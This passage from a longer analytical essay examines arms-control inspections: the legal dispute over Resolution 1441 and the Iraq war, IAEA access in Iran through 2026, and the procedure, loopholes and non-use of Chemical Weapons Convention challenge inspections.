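The threat grew much larger after the attacks of 11 September 2001. On 12 September 2002 President George W. Bush told the UN General Assembly that the Council had to enforce its resolutions on Iraq. Four days later Iraq agreed to let inspectors return. In October Congress authorised Bush to use force.

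The Council adopted Resolution 1441 on 8 November by 15 votes to none. The resolution decided that Iraq "has been and remains in material breach" of its obligations and gave it "a final opportunity to comply". Iraq had until 8 December to submit a complete declaration of its weapons programs. Inspectors gained the right to interview officials in private and to freeze a site by halting all movement around it, a power that would have helped them outside the ministries in 1996. False statements in the declaration, together with a failure to cooperate, would be a further material breach, which the Council would meet to assess. The Council had already warned Iraq that it would face "serious consequences".

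All fifteen Council members could vote for the resolution because it left open who would decide on war. The American and British ambassadors told the Council that it contained no "automaticity", meaning that a breach would not by itself trigger force. China, France and Russia said the same in writing that day. But the American ambassador added that nothing in the text stopped a state from enforcing earlier resolutions on its own.

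In early 2003 Britain, Spain and the United States sought a second resolution, and they withdrew their draft on 17 March when it could not pass. They then had to find their legal authority in older texts. Their argument runs as follows:

1. In November 1990 the Council's Resolution 678 authorised states helping Kuwait to use "all necessary means" to drive Iraq out and to restore peace in the area.
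2. Resolution 687 suspended that authority with a ceasefire but did not cancel it, and the ceasefire depended on Iraq disarming.
3. A material breach of the ceasefire terms therefore revives the authority to use force.
4. Resolution 1441 established that Iraq was in material breach, and Iraq then wasted its final opportunity.

The argument had been made before. After the American, British and French raids of January 1993, UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali said that they had a mandate under Resolution 678. Washington and London justified the December 1998 strikes, Operation Desert Fox, in a similar way, relying on the Security Council's condemnations of Iraq earlier that year.

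Its critics mainly attacked the third step. They said the ceasefire was an arrangement between Iraq and the Council, so only the Council could declare it over. Resolution 687 left any further steps to the Council. In January 1993 the Council had at least declared a material breach shortly before the raids, whereas in 2003 most of its members wanted inspections to continue. Critics also pointed out that the Council had used the phrase "all necessary means" to authorise war in 1990 and chose not to use it in 2002. They saw little point in requiring the Council to meet and assess a breach if any member could go to war whatever the Council concluded.

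Even the British government's chief legal adviser, Peter Goldsmith, had doubts. He told the prime minister, Tony Blair, on 7 March 2003 that a second resolution would be the safest legal course, though a reasonable case could be made without one. Ten days later he told Parliament in a short statement that the authority to use force had revived, and he left out his doubts. Elizabeth Wilmshurst, a senior lawyer at the Foreign Office, resigned because she thought the war unlawful. A Dutch official commission concluded in 2010 that Resolution 1441 could not reasonably be read as authorising the war.

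The objections to the revival argument are stronger. It leaves each state free to decide that a ceasefire made by the Council has ended, while the text of Resolution 1441 suggests that this decision belongs to the Council. That matters for inspections as much as for war, because a host needs to know whose judgement of its cooperation will count. Hans Blix reported to the Council and was still asking it for more time in March 2003, but Washington decided to invade.

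Iraq's willingness to keep cooperating until the inspectors left still fits the inequality. If the regime would lose everything in an invasion, even a small chance of preventing one is worth a great deal. With that loss set at 1,000, lowering the chance of attack by 4 percentage points is worth 40, more than the value of the secrets in the table.

### The case for threats, and inspections backed by troops

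Threats got inspectors into Iraq. Iraq gave way after the raids of January 1993, during the military build-up of February 1998, in November 1998 when bombers were already in the air, and in September 2002. Blix accepted that Iraq would not have readmitted inspectors without American military pressure. Promises and condemnations had failed to bring them back for almost four years.

Weak threats worked less well. Eisenstadt contrasted June 1993, when the Council warned of "serious consequences" and American missiles hit Iraq's intelligence headquarters soon afterwards, with late 1996, when the Council merely "deplored" Iraq's refusal to release missile engines. The comparison is loose, because the United States fired those missiles in response to an alleged plot to kill former President Bush. Eisenstadt was also wrong to think that Iraq still had working Scuds. His general point is better supported,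 since Iraq tested the Council more often when its members were divided.

In the late summer of 2002 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, published *Iraq: A New Approach*, which proposed "coercive inspections" backed by a standing threat of force. The Council would create a multinational military force to accompany the inspectors. Its troops could force their way into a site and close the surrounding roads and airspace so that nothing left before the inspectors arrived. In return, the United States would promise not to attack Iraq as long as the inspections were working.

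That promise was the best part of the plan. It would have made d large, because Iraq would have known that it could prevent a war by cooperating. The troops were a more doubtful addition. They could have ended the long waits outside ministries, but foreign soldiers driving through Baghdad would have exposed far more than weapons sites, and one exchange of fire at a gate could have started the war that the plan was meant to prevent. The plan also relied on Washington to say when inspections had stopped working. Early American drafts of Resolution 1441 included armed escorts, which other Council members opposed. The final text kept the right to freeze a site but gave the inspectors no troops to enforce it. UNMOVIC got into nearly every site it wanted without them, while an army gathered across the border in Kuwait.

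### Iran since June 2025

Iran had been admitting IAEA inspectors to its declared nuclear plants under a safeguards agreement in force since 1974, but had reduced their access in 2021. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to explain signs of nuclear work at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States struck three nuclear facilities. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and decided by the end of June to withdraw its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

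Inspectors then regained some access. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, and Iran's foreign minister agreed on new procedures in Cairo that September. By November inspectors had visited almost all the undamaged facilities in Tehran, though none of the bombed ones (IAEA 2025). But the UN sanctions that a 2015 nuclear deal had suspended came back into force at the end of September, and on 20 November the board passed another resolution demanding information. Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day, so in this case more pressure led to less access.

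On 28 February 2026, two days after American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva with Grossi present, the United States and Israel attacked again, and the IAEA stopped work a second time. In June Pakistan brokered a 14-point memorandum between Washington and Tehran. Outlook India's *Iran Declares Islamabad Agreement in Full Crisis Mode* (2026) lists generous terms, including an end to the American naval blockade within 30 days, a $300 billion reconstruction program and a timetable for scrapping sanctions. Iran was to dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision. Grossi said the deal required access for inspectors, while Tehran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final agreement, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*. American strikes resumed in July after a dispute over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz,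 and Iran suspended its commitments before the disagreement over access was resolved.

On 9 September the board voted by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China, which can veto Council action, voted against. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organization, told AFP that the move was "an exercise in futility" (*IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'*, 2026).

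Iran's legal defence is that war has made inspections impossible. *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (Najafi, 2026) cites the articles of the Vienna Convention on impossibility and on a fundamental change of circumstances, and notes that the IAEA itself withdrew for safety reasons. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no technical or nuclear safety reason now kept inspectors away, in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). Their reply answers only part of the objection, since the danger Iran described was further bombing. The bigger weakness in Iran's argument is that Iran let inspectors into the Bushehr power plant in June 2026, after attacks on the site that spring, but kept them out of other facilities that the 2025 strikes had not touched. Najafi also said that Iran had never suspended its obligations,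 which is hard to reconcile with the law of July 2025.

Iran's political reasons for refusing inspectors are easier to follow. It was attacked after a board vote, a round of talks and a signed memorandum, so it has little reason to think that admitting inspectors would make another attack less likely. It may also fear that inspections would show its enemies what survived the strikes. The main secret is its stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from weapons grade. The IAEA put the stock at 440.9 kilograms just before the first strikes, enough for ten bombs if enriched further. The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, but it cannot check. Refusing inspectors has not protected Iran from attack either, and it has left other governments to imagine the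 worst.

The standoff was unresolved in November 2026. In a report on 13 November the IAEA proposed "incremental steps" towards normal inspections, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran's deputy foreign minister ruled out visits to the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. Murphy (2026) reported on 19 November in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter. Ten days later Mohammad Eslami, Iran's nuclear chief, said that the IAEA could not demand inspections of sites under threat while refusing to condemn the strikes on them, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without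 condemning strikes* (2026).

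## How a chemical-weapons challenge inspection works

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can start a challenge inspection by accusing another member, without a Security Council vote or a threat of war. Inspectors should be inside the suspected site within five days of the accused government learning where they are going. Article IX of the convention creates the right to request an inspection, and Part X of its Verification Annex sets out the procedure and most of the deadlines. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site publishes the two texts as *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* and *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 16 years, according to Gade (2013), in *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*, so no unwilling host tested the deadlines in that time.

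### The request

A suspicious government can begin by asking questions, either directly or through the OPCW's Executive Council, a body of 41 member states. Either way, the other government has to answer within 10 days. If the answers are poor, the Council can have experts examine the matter. After 60 days, the accuser can ask for a special session of the conference of members, which is held if a third of the members support it.

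The accusing state may request a challenge inspection without asking questions first. Questions cost less and cause less offense, but they give a guilty government at least 10 days of warning.

Before filing a request, the accuser can ask the Director-General, who heads the OPCW, whether inspectors are ready to go. The request gives the accused state, the airport or other point of entry, the size and type of the site, and an observer the accuser wants to send. It also states which rule the accused may have broken and how, and includes "all appropriate information" on which the suspicion is based.

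That phrase does not require a government to hand over secret intelligence, according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. An accuser can name places that include the other state's ships, aircraft and military bases abroad, according to the same commentary.

The accusing country does not have to give the site's location in its request. It can wait until shortly before the inspectors land, then supply map coordinates, to the nearest second if possible, and a diagram of the site boundary it wants.

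### Twelve hours to stop it

The request goes to the Director-General and the Executive Council at the same time. The Director-General acknowledges it within an hour, checks that it is complete and starts assembling a team. The Council has 12 hours from receipt to call off the inspection, and may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.

Stopping an inspection takes the votes of three-quarters of all the Council's members, or 31 of 41. Because the rule counts all members, not just those voting, a state that abstains or stays away in effect helps the inspection go ahead. The accuser and the accused cannot vote. If both sit on the Council, 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of them don't vote to stop it. If neither sits on the Council, the number is eleven.

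The rule was a compromise, according to the American commentary. Some developing countries feared abuse and wanted the Council to approve each inspection, while the United States and others wanted inspections to be automatic. The result is much closer to the American position, because 31 governments would rarely agree within half a day to block an inspection.

The accused government is officially told of the request at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the point of entry, which may be days after the accuser filed it. But an accused government that sits on the Council sees the request immediately. It learns that somebody has accused it, what the accusation is, and the size and type of the site, but not yet the location. A state with only one secret nerve-agent laboratory could probably work out the location from that.

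### From the airport to the fence

Suppose the inspectors land at noon on a Monday and the host takes all the time the treaty allows at each step. The host must have received notice, including the site's location, by midnight on Sunday.

The Director-General picks the team from inspectors specially designated for this work, and none may be a citizen of the accusing or the accused state. On arrival, the inspectors show the host their mandate, a set of instructions based on the accuser's request. The team and the host then settle the site's boundary.

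The accuser has drawn a requested perimeter, which must run at least 10 metres outside any building and must not cut through an existing security fence. The host has until noon on Tuesday, 24 hours after the landing, to accept it or propose an alternative.

The alternative perimeter must contain the whole requested area, so a host cannot use it to exclude a building. The host can only move the line outwards, and the new line should stay close to the original, for instance by keeping a short, uniform distance from it. Moving the line still helps a host with something to hide, because until the inspectors get inside, they have to work in a strip no more than 50 metres wide around the outside of the new line.

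The host must bring the team to the perimeter by midnight on Tuesday, 36 hours after the landing, even if the two sides haven't agreed where the perimeter runs. If they still disagree, they can negotiate there for another 72 hours, until midnight on Friday, when the host's line becomes the final perimeter. But the host must also let the inspectors inside the requested perimeter by that same midnight, 108 hours after the landing, so getting its own line doesn't give it more time.

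Inspectors can enter declared sites much sooner. If the site is a chemical plant or weapons store that the host has already reported to the OPCW, the inspectors must be at its perimeter within 24 hours. The briefing and the discussion of their plan may then take no more than three hours, so they could be inside by three o'clock on Tuesday afternoon. For declared laboratories and test sites that once served a weapons program, the host may negotiate for up to 12 hours after the team reaches the perimeter before it must begin giving access.

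The difference has practical reasons, since the OPCW already knows a declared site's boundaries and may have an agreement on how to inspect it. The effect is still perverse, because the host gets four times as long to prepare a site it has kept secret as one it has reported.

### What could leave before the inspectors enter

On the slowest schedule, inspectors enter the site five days after the notice, and the rules for watching its exits tighten during that time.

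| Time | Hours from landing | Who records vehicles leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Midnight Sunday to midnight Monday | 12 hours before to 12 hours after | Nobody has to |
| Midnight Monday to midnight Tuesday | 12 to 36 | The host, with logs, photographs or video, unless it lets inspectors do it |
| Midnight Tuesday to midnight Friday | 36 to 108 | The inspectors, from outside the perimeter |

The first day is the biggest gap. A host notified on Sunday night can drive away filled shells, drums of chemicals and whole pieces of equipment before it has to log any lorries. After that, the host keeps the log itself, so a guilty one can leave things out.

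Once the inspectors reach the perimeter, they can photograph traffic and check vehicles leaving the site. The host may keep a vehicle's contents hidden if it offers other evidence that the load is innocent. Inspectors may not search people or departing private cars, so anyone who works at the site can take papers or a computer drive home in a bag.

The convention also does not require the host to stop work inside, and monitoring at the exits may not "unreasonably hamper or delay" the site's normal operation. Staff could spend five days washing out vessels, repainting walls and burning documents. UNSCOM waited outside Iraq's Ministry of Irrigation for a much shorter time and still suspected that papers had disappeared.

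Some evidence is harder to remove. As soon as inspectors arrive, they can take air, soil, wipe and waste-water samples at the perimeter and point their instruments into the site. Nerve agents leave breakdown products that can last for years, as the disputed traces of VX on Iraqi warheads suggested. A factory that had made tonnes of agent would be hard to clean in five days, but it might be possible to clean a laboratory that had made a few hundred grams, and someone could carry out the plan for a future factory.

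### Managed access: a worked example

Suppose the accuser says that chemists at an army laboratory are making sarin, a nerve agent. The laboratory has 20 rooms, and in some of them engineers are developing a secret missile guidance system unrelated to chemical weapons. The host has to let the inspectors in while keeping the guidance system secret.

The inspection begins with a briefing, in which the host gives the inspectors a scale map of the site, explains the safety rules and says which rooms and equipment it considers sensitive. The inspectors then write a plan of where they want to go, and the two sides negotiate how much they will see in each place. The treaty obliges the host to allow "the greatest degree of access", subject to any constitutional limits on searches, but it also lets the host take whatever measures it needs to protect national security, such as clearing papers out of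 the offices, covering the guidance equipment, logging off the computers and switching off displays.

The inspectors are looking for signs of chemical weapons, not missile parts. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* lists equipment that distinguishes a weapons plant from an ordinary one, including reactors made of high-nickel or other corrosion-resistant alloys, special air filters and waste controls, and safety shields. So a covered rack in the guidance laboratory is a problem only because the inspectors cannot tell what is under the cover.

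Whenever the host holds something back, it has to make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that the thing has no connection with the accusation. There are several ways to do it:

- Lift a corner of the cover, so that the inspectors can see circuit boards and no pipework.
- Let them look into a closed room from the doorway, or admit a single inspector.
- Let them take samples on condition that the analysis reports only whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present. The samples would then say nothing about any secret materials.
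- Let them choose a few rooms at random.

How much the last offer is worth depends on the number of rooms. If the host lets the inspectors pick 5 of the 20, and one room holds a sarin laboratory, they have a 25 per cent chance of choosing it. If the work occupies two rooms, the chance of choosing at least one of them is:

1 − (15 × 14) / (20 × 19) ≈ 45 per cent

These are poor odds of catching a cheat in one visit. They improve if the host does not know which rooms the inspectors will pick, because it must then clean all of them. They improve much more if the inspectors can also sample the drains and ventilation that all 20 rooms share.

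The sampling condition has a weakness too. The convention allows research on protection against chemical weapons, so an army might legally keep small amounts of nerve agent to test gas masks. If the laboratory has declared such work, finding sarin there would not prove a violation, because legality would depend on how much it made. A test that detects only presence or absence cannot measure that, so the inspectors would need production records.

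The inspectors must also begin with the least intrusive methods, collect only facts that bear on the accusation and discard anything irrelevant. They can fly over the site only if the host agrees. They can spend at most 84 hours inside, excluding briefings, unless the host allows more. On the slowest schedule, they would have to leave by about noon on the following Tuesday.

Inspectors cannot open a door that the host keeps shut, even if the host offers nothing in exchange. The treaty forbids a host from citing secrecy to hide a violation, but nobody on site has the power to decide whether it is doing so. An innocent host therefore has good reason to be generous with access, but a guilty host can offer the same covered equipment, views from doorways and samples after trying to remove the evidence.

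### The observer and the report

The accuser's observer, if the host accepts one, travels with the inspectors but is not part of the team, and may come from a third country. The host decides how far the observer may go inside the perimeter, but must provide a means of communication, and the observer can speak to the accuser's embassy throughout. The inspectors must tell the observer what they find and consider the observer's recommendations. This gives the accuser an almost live account of the inspection, openly and by right, whereas the governments that supplied UNSCOM's inspectors had to rely on private briefings.

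Within 72 hours of returning to base, the inspectors send a preliminary report to the Director-General, who passes it to both governments and the Executive Council. The accused government sees a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection's end, and the final version is due within 30. The government can ask the OPCW to leave out confidential details unrelated to chemical weapons, but the OPCW decides whether to do so. The final report covers the facts and how much access the government gave, so a government that refused access cannot expect the report to clear it. The most detailed findings go in an appendix that stays at the OPCW.

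### Verdicts, abuse and the United Nations

The Executive Council reviews the report and considers whether the host has broken the convention, whether the request fell within the convention's scope, and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. The host and the accuser can both take part. The United States reads the convention as letting the Council address these concerns but not rule that a violation took place. Some developing countries had wanted an international body to decide, while the United States and others wanted each government to judge for itself, and the text does not clearly settle the question. Two governments could therefore read the same report and disagree about whether the host broke the convention, much as Security Council members disagreed over Iraq.

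The penalty for abusing the right to request an inspection is light. The Council must examine whether the offending government should bear some of the inspection's cost, and Article IX specifies no other penalty. Even that money could be hard to collect from the United States, because the second condition in *U.S. Senate's Conditions to Ratification of the CWC* (1997) forbids any US payment under this provision unless Congress approves it.

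If the Executive Council thinks a host has broken the rules, it can ask the host to fix the problem by a deadline and then recommend action to the conference of members. Under Article XII, the conference can suspend a member's rights and recommend collective measures against it. In especially grave cases, the conference refers the matter to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. If the case is also urgent, the Executive Council goes to the UN directly. The system then loses its main advantage, because any of the five permanent members can again veto binding measures against the host.

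### How American law narrows the duty

According to the American commentary, a member challenged under the convention has no right to refuse an inspection, whereas the treaty on conventional forces in Europe allows refusal. But section 307 of the US Congress's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* lets the president deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States if the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security, and that section is still in the US Code.

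The same act lets the owner of a private site withhold consent "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses, the government must get a criminal search warrant from a judge, which requires probable cause to believe that somebody has broken the law. The judge sees whatever evidence the accuser supplied. Once a court has authorized the inspection, anyone who obstructs it faces a fine of up to $25,000 a day and up to a year in prison.

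The convention lets an accuser keep its best intelligence to itself, but an American judge may need that intelligence to find probable cause. A foreign government's request could therefore satisfy the OPCW and still fail in an American court, or succeed only after that government had shown the FBI what it knew. The judge would also have to issue the warrant before the 108 hours ran out. At government laboratories, the state controls the site and can agree to an inspection, so the president's power to refuse is the more serious obstacle.

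The act also bans sending any sample taken in the United States to a foreign laboratory. The Senate had demanded this in 1997, and the president certified it to Congress as a condition of joining the convention. If the United States were accused of a violation, other members would have to accept an analysis of the samples done on American soil.

The convention gives some support to the warrant rule, since Part X directs a host to take account of its constitutional obligations on searches, and the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. An American negotiator could also fairly say that the Senate would never have approved the treaty without such conditions. The president's right to refuse an inspection and the sample ban are harder to defend. No clause in Article IX allows such a refusal, and under the Vienna Convention a state cannot excuse a breach by pointing to its own law. The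 sample ban protects commercial and military secrets, but managed access already protects them by letting the host limit what the analysis reports.

American law weakens the reciprocity that challenge inspections depend on, in which each government accepts what it can demand from others. The United States can request an inspection of a foreign laboratory based on intelligence it doesn't share, and expect the samples to go to laboratories abroad. If another government made the same request about an American site, the inspection could require a judge's approval, the president could refuse it, and the samples could be barred from leaving the country. A host that wanted to keep inspectors out could copy the American law, and the United States would struggle to object. The risk is theoretical so far, since the president may never use the power to refuse, but other governments have to plan for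 the possibility that he will.

### Compared with UNSCOM

| | Challenge inspection | UNSCOM in Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start one | Any CWC member, unless 31 of the Executive Council's 41 members vote to stop it | UNSCOM itself, under a standing Security Council mandate |
| Places covered | Anywhere under another member's jurisdiction or control | Anywhere in Iraq |
| Notice | At least 12 hours before landing | None; a team could announce itself at the gate |
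| Latest time for entry | 108 hours after landing, or about 27 at most declared sites | Immediate, though Iraq could delay entry to "sensitive" sites from 1996 |
| Vehicles | Inspectors may check those leaving, except private cars | Inspectors could stop and search any vehicle |
| What the host may conceal | Anything unrelated to chemical weapons, if it offers other proof | Nothing, under the Security Council's resolutions |
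| Choice of inspectors | The Director-General, excluding citizens of the accuser and the host | UNSCOM, including citizens of Iraq's recent enemies |
| Aircraft | Only with the host's agreement | UNSCOM's own flights across the whole country |
| Samples | Inside the site, subject to negotiation; none may leave the United States | UNSCOM could send them abroad |
| Duration | 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more | No limit |
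| If the host refuses | A report to all members, then possible measures and referral to the UN | Continued trade sanctions and, at times, air strikes |

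## Why states have avoided challenge inspections

No government had ever requested a challenge inspection as of 7 July 2025, the OPCW's Director-General told the Executive Council in *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Nor had any government requested an investigation of alleged use, the procedure for a state that believes someone has used chemical weapons against it. There is no sign of a request since. In March 2026 Barry de Vries, a legal researcher at the University of Giessen, still described states as hesitant to request challenge inspections, in the Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (2026).

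Members have openly accused one another of breaking the Chemical Weapons Convention, sometimes with laboratory results as evidence, but each time they chose a response other than a challenge inspection.

### Iran and Guantánamo

The United States never requested a challenge inspection, although it said at the convention's first review conference, in 2003, that Iran had stockpiled blister, blood and choking agents and had made some nerve agents. Iran denied the charge and accused the United States of violating the convention, partly through the American law implementing it. Masahiko Asada, a Japanese international lawyer, recounts the exchange in Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006). In 2002 John Bolton, a senior State Department official, had said that challenge inspections "may in some cases be the most appropriate mechanism". Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge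 Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, took the remark as a sign of new interest.

Cuba accused the United States of breaking the convention at Guantánamo Bay, the American naval base on Cuban soil. By Asada's reading, Cuba could have demanded an inspection there. The United States has "complete jurisdiction and control" over the base, so it would have been the inspected state, and Cuba would have had to help the inspectors reach it. Cuba would probably have been glad to help, but it did not request an inspection either.

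### Barzah

Barzah, a research centre outside Damascus, belonged to the agency that the US Treasury held responsible for Syria's unconventional weapons. In November 2016 the OPCW's Executive Council ordered inspections there twice a year, with sampling and access to every room. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, an article by Greengarden, an American law student, describes what followed. On 19 January 2017 Syria learned that inspectors would come ten days later. It asked for a delay on security grounds, and the inspectors did not get in until 25 February. Even then they did not see every area. In March 2018 the OPCW reported that the last two inspections had found no listed chemicals and nothing inconsistent with the convention.

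On 7 April 2018 a chlorine attack on the Syrian town of Douma killed about 43 people. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites, including Barzah.

Greengarden argues that the three governments should have requested a challenge inspection instead. Paul Walker of Green Cross International, an environmental group, asked why a government with intelligence good enough to choose targets had not used it to request an inspection. One reason is probably that inspectors would have written another clean report. Chlorine is not on the convention's lists and has many ordinary uses, so a few cylinders at a laboratory that claimed to make medicines would have proved little. The three governments also wanted to punish Syria for Douma, which no inspection could do.

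### The Novichok poisonings

In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents the Soviet Union had developed. Dawn Sturgess, a British woman, later died after accidental contact with a container of it. In August 2020 Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, fell ill in Siberia, and laboratories in Germany, France and Sweden found a Novichok in his samples.

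Britain blamed Russian intelligence for the Salisbury attack, and Navalny blamed it for his own poisoning. Britain and Germany asked the OPCW for help on their own territory, where its inspectors needed nobody else's permission, and the OPCW confirmed the poison's identity in each case. Members also added the Novichoks to the convention's list of the most dangerous chemicals from June 2020, so that states had to declare them, as Bertha (2021) explains in *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

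Inspectors also nearly went to Russia by invitation. On 1 October 2020 Russia asked the OPCW to consider sending experts, and the Director-General replied the next day that a team could leave at short notice, according to Diplomat Magazine's *OPCW Responds to Russian Federation Request Regarding Allegations of Chemical Weapons Use* (2020). The two sides then disagreed over the terms, and the talks broke down. Russia's Permanent Representation to the OPCW (2021) said that it mainly wanted joint analysis of samples that Russian doctors had taken in Omsk, where they first treated Navalny. Other members wanted to know why Russia could not accept the standard terms for such a visit.

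In October 2021, 45 states formally questioned Russia under Article IX. Russia replied two days later with more than 230 pages, mostly official correspondence, and put its own questions to France, Germany, Sweden, Britain and the OPCW, according to the Arms Control Association's *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny*.

### Navalny's death

Navalny died in an Arctic prison colony in February 2024. Two years later, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that their laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin from the skin of South American frogs, in samples from his body. On 5 March 2026 they asked the Executive Council to obtain clarification from Russia, a much weaker step than a challenge inspection. Russia replied on 13 March, within the ten-day limit. France wrote again on 4 May, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (Dated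 4 May 2026)* (2026). By then 60 days had passed since the request, and the five states could seek a special session for the first time.

Russia's public answers gave the accusers little useful information. Russia argued that epibatidine falls outside the convention, according to Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*. As de Vries explains, this is wrong because the convention's text covers any toxic chemical used as a weapon, including animal toxins. Vladimir Tarabrin, Russia's envoy to the OPCW, also suggested that somebody in the West had added the toxin to the samples (TASS's *Russia's permanent OPCW rep suggests West falsified Navalny results*). In July he told the state news agency RIA Novosti that Russia was providing all its clarifications on time.

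The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish American think tank, wanted the five to go further. In its *Russia’s Alleged Use of Chemical Weapon To Murder Alexei Navalny* (2026), Andrea Stricker called for inspections at suspected weapons sites in Russia and for suspending Russia's voting rights if it refused. At the conference of members that November, Britain called Russia the gravest threat to the convention but did not ask for an inspection there.

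### Toxic chemicals in Ukraine

Ukraine has reported more than 10,000 Russian breaches of the convention since the full-scale invasion of 2022, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 110th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. Most of the argument concerns riot control agents such as tear gas. Ukraine invited OPCW experts to its territory, and Britain counts three OPCW reports that confirm violations along the front. In November 2026 Ukraine published a national investigation that blamed Russia. In its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, the UK government called for the OPCW itself to identify those responsible as the next step.

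Russia makes the same accusation against Ukraine and has not requested a challenge inspection either. Izvestia, a pro-government Russian newspaper, reported in November 2026 that Moscow hoped OPCW experts would visit in 2027.

A challenge inspection would help neither side much. The convention bans riot control agents as a method of warfare but lets states keep them for policing, so finding tear gas in a Russian depot would not prove a breach. The evidence of a breach is at the front, in spent grenades, soil samples and casualties.

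### When a request pays

An accuser gains by requesting an inspection when:

p × d × B > (1 − p × d) × C + D

Here p is the chance that the accused state is breaking the convention, and d is the chance that inspectors will find the violation if there is one. B is the benefit of exposing it, and C is the harm to the accuser from a clean report. D is the diplomatic damage the accuser suffers whatever the inspectors find. D also includes the risks of a retaliatory request and of exposing an intelligence source, since both arise as soon as the accuser names a site.

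Suppose an accuser is 90 per cent sure of a violation and inspectors have a 30 per cent chance of finding it. Then p × d is 0.27, and the accuser needs:

B > (0.73 / 0.27) × C + D / 0.27 ≈ 2.7 × C + 3.7 × D

So the benefit of exposing the violation has to be about 2.7 times the harm from a clean report, even if the request does no diplomatic damage. The table keeps p at 0.9 and varies d. The figures are invented.

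| What the inspectors are looking for | d | Benefit needed if D is zero |
|---|---|---|
| A factory that has made tonnes of agent | 0.8 | 0.4 × C |
| A modest production line with some time to clean up | 0.3 | 2.7 × C |
| A laboratory that made a few grams years ago | 0.05 | 21 × C |

Better evidence of guilt would lower the multiple only slightly. If the accuser in the middle row became completely certain, it would fall from 2.7 to 2.3. Doubling the inspectors' chance of success to 60 per cent would instead cut it to about 0.9.

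By the same arithmetic as for the clean visits in Iraq, someone who was 90 per cent sure of a violation should still be about 86 per cent sure after a clean report from this inspection. But Asada expects that much of the public would treat the report as proof of innocence, which would make it harder for a country like the United States to act alone against the suspect. He thinks Washington would rather leave a state under suspicion than see it falsely cleared. A clean report can therefore harm the accuser, largely because people misread it.

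The rule leaves out the accuser's alternatives. A request that passes the test is still a poor choice if the accuser can get most of the same benefit by asking for something milder.

### How well the explanations fit

In most recent cases, states avoided challenge inspections because they had milder options. In its 2025 update, the OPCW said that members had asked for ad hoc missions instead, and listed Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Syria, Ukraine and Britain as places where it had carried them out. Most of these hosts wanted the help. The missions could identify the poison, and in Syria a special team later identified government forces as responsible in four reports, according to the OPCW (2026). But a visit to Salisbury or Berlin could not show where a Novichok had been made. Milder options also do not explain Iran's case, because the accusation was about secret production and the United States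 could not invite inspectors to a victim's territory.

The time available for cleaning explains well why no state requested an inspection over the Novichok cases. RFE/RL's *In Aftermath Of Navalny Poisoning, Chemical-Weapons Group Tiptoes Toward Unprecedented Step* quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence specialist at George Mason University, who predicted in 2021 that nobody would request one because Russia had had "plenty of time to sanitize sites". If a state had requested an inspection in the week after the Salisbury attack, a laboratory would have had only days to clean up, but by October 2021 it had had three and a half years. The treaty's notice period of about five days added little to that. A large production plant might still have held traces, but making poison for an assassination doesn't require one.

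Koblentz also raised the risk to intelligence sources. Britain would have needed extremely good information on where to take samples, and using it might have revealed to Russia how Britain got it. The same risk arises whenever the accuser knows about a hidden room from an agent or an intercept. It is a weak explanation for Barzah, because governments that bomb a building have already revealed that they suspect it. It has no bearing on Ukraine, where the evidence is on the accuser's own side of the front.

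States have reason to fear a clean report, but two clean inspections of Barzah did not stop the allies from firing missiles at it. The inspections did give critics an argument, and Greengarden uses them to question why the allies chose that target.

The risk of retaliation matters most to the United States. Iran and Russia both answered accusations with counter-accusations, and Russia did so within two days, using the same article of the convention. A retaliatory request to inspect an American site would force the president either to admit inspectors or to use the power of refusal in American law. Britain has less to fear. It has run trial challenge inspections at its own government sites, and Tucker records that John Walker of the Foreign Office concluded from them that "no building is so sensitive that some form of access cannot be provided".

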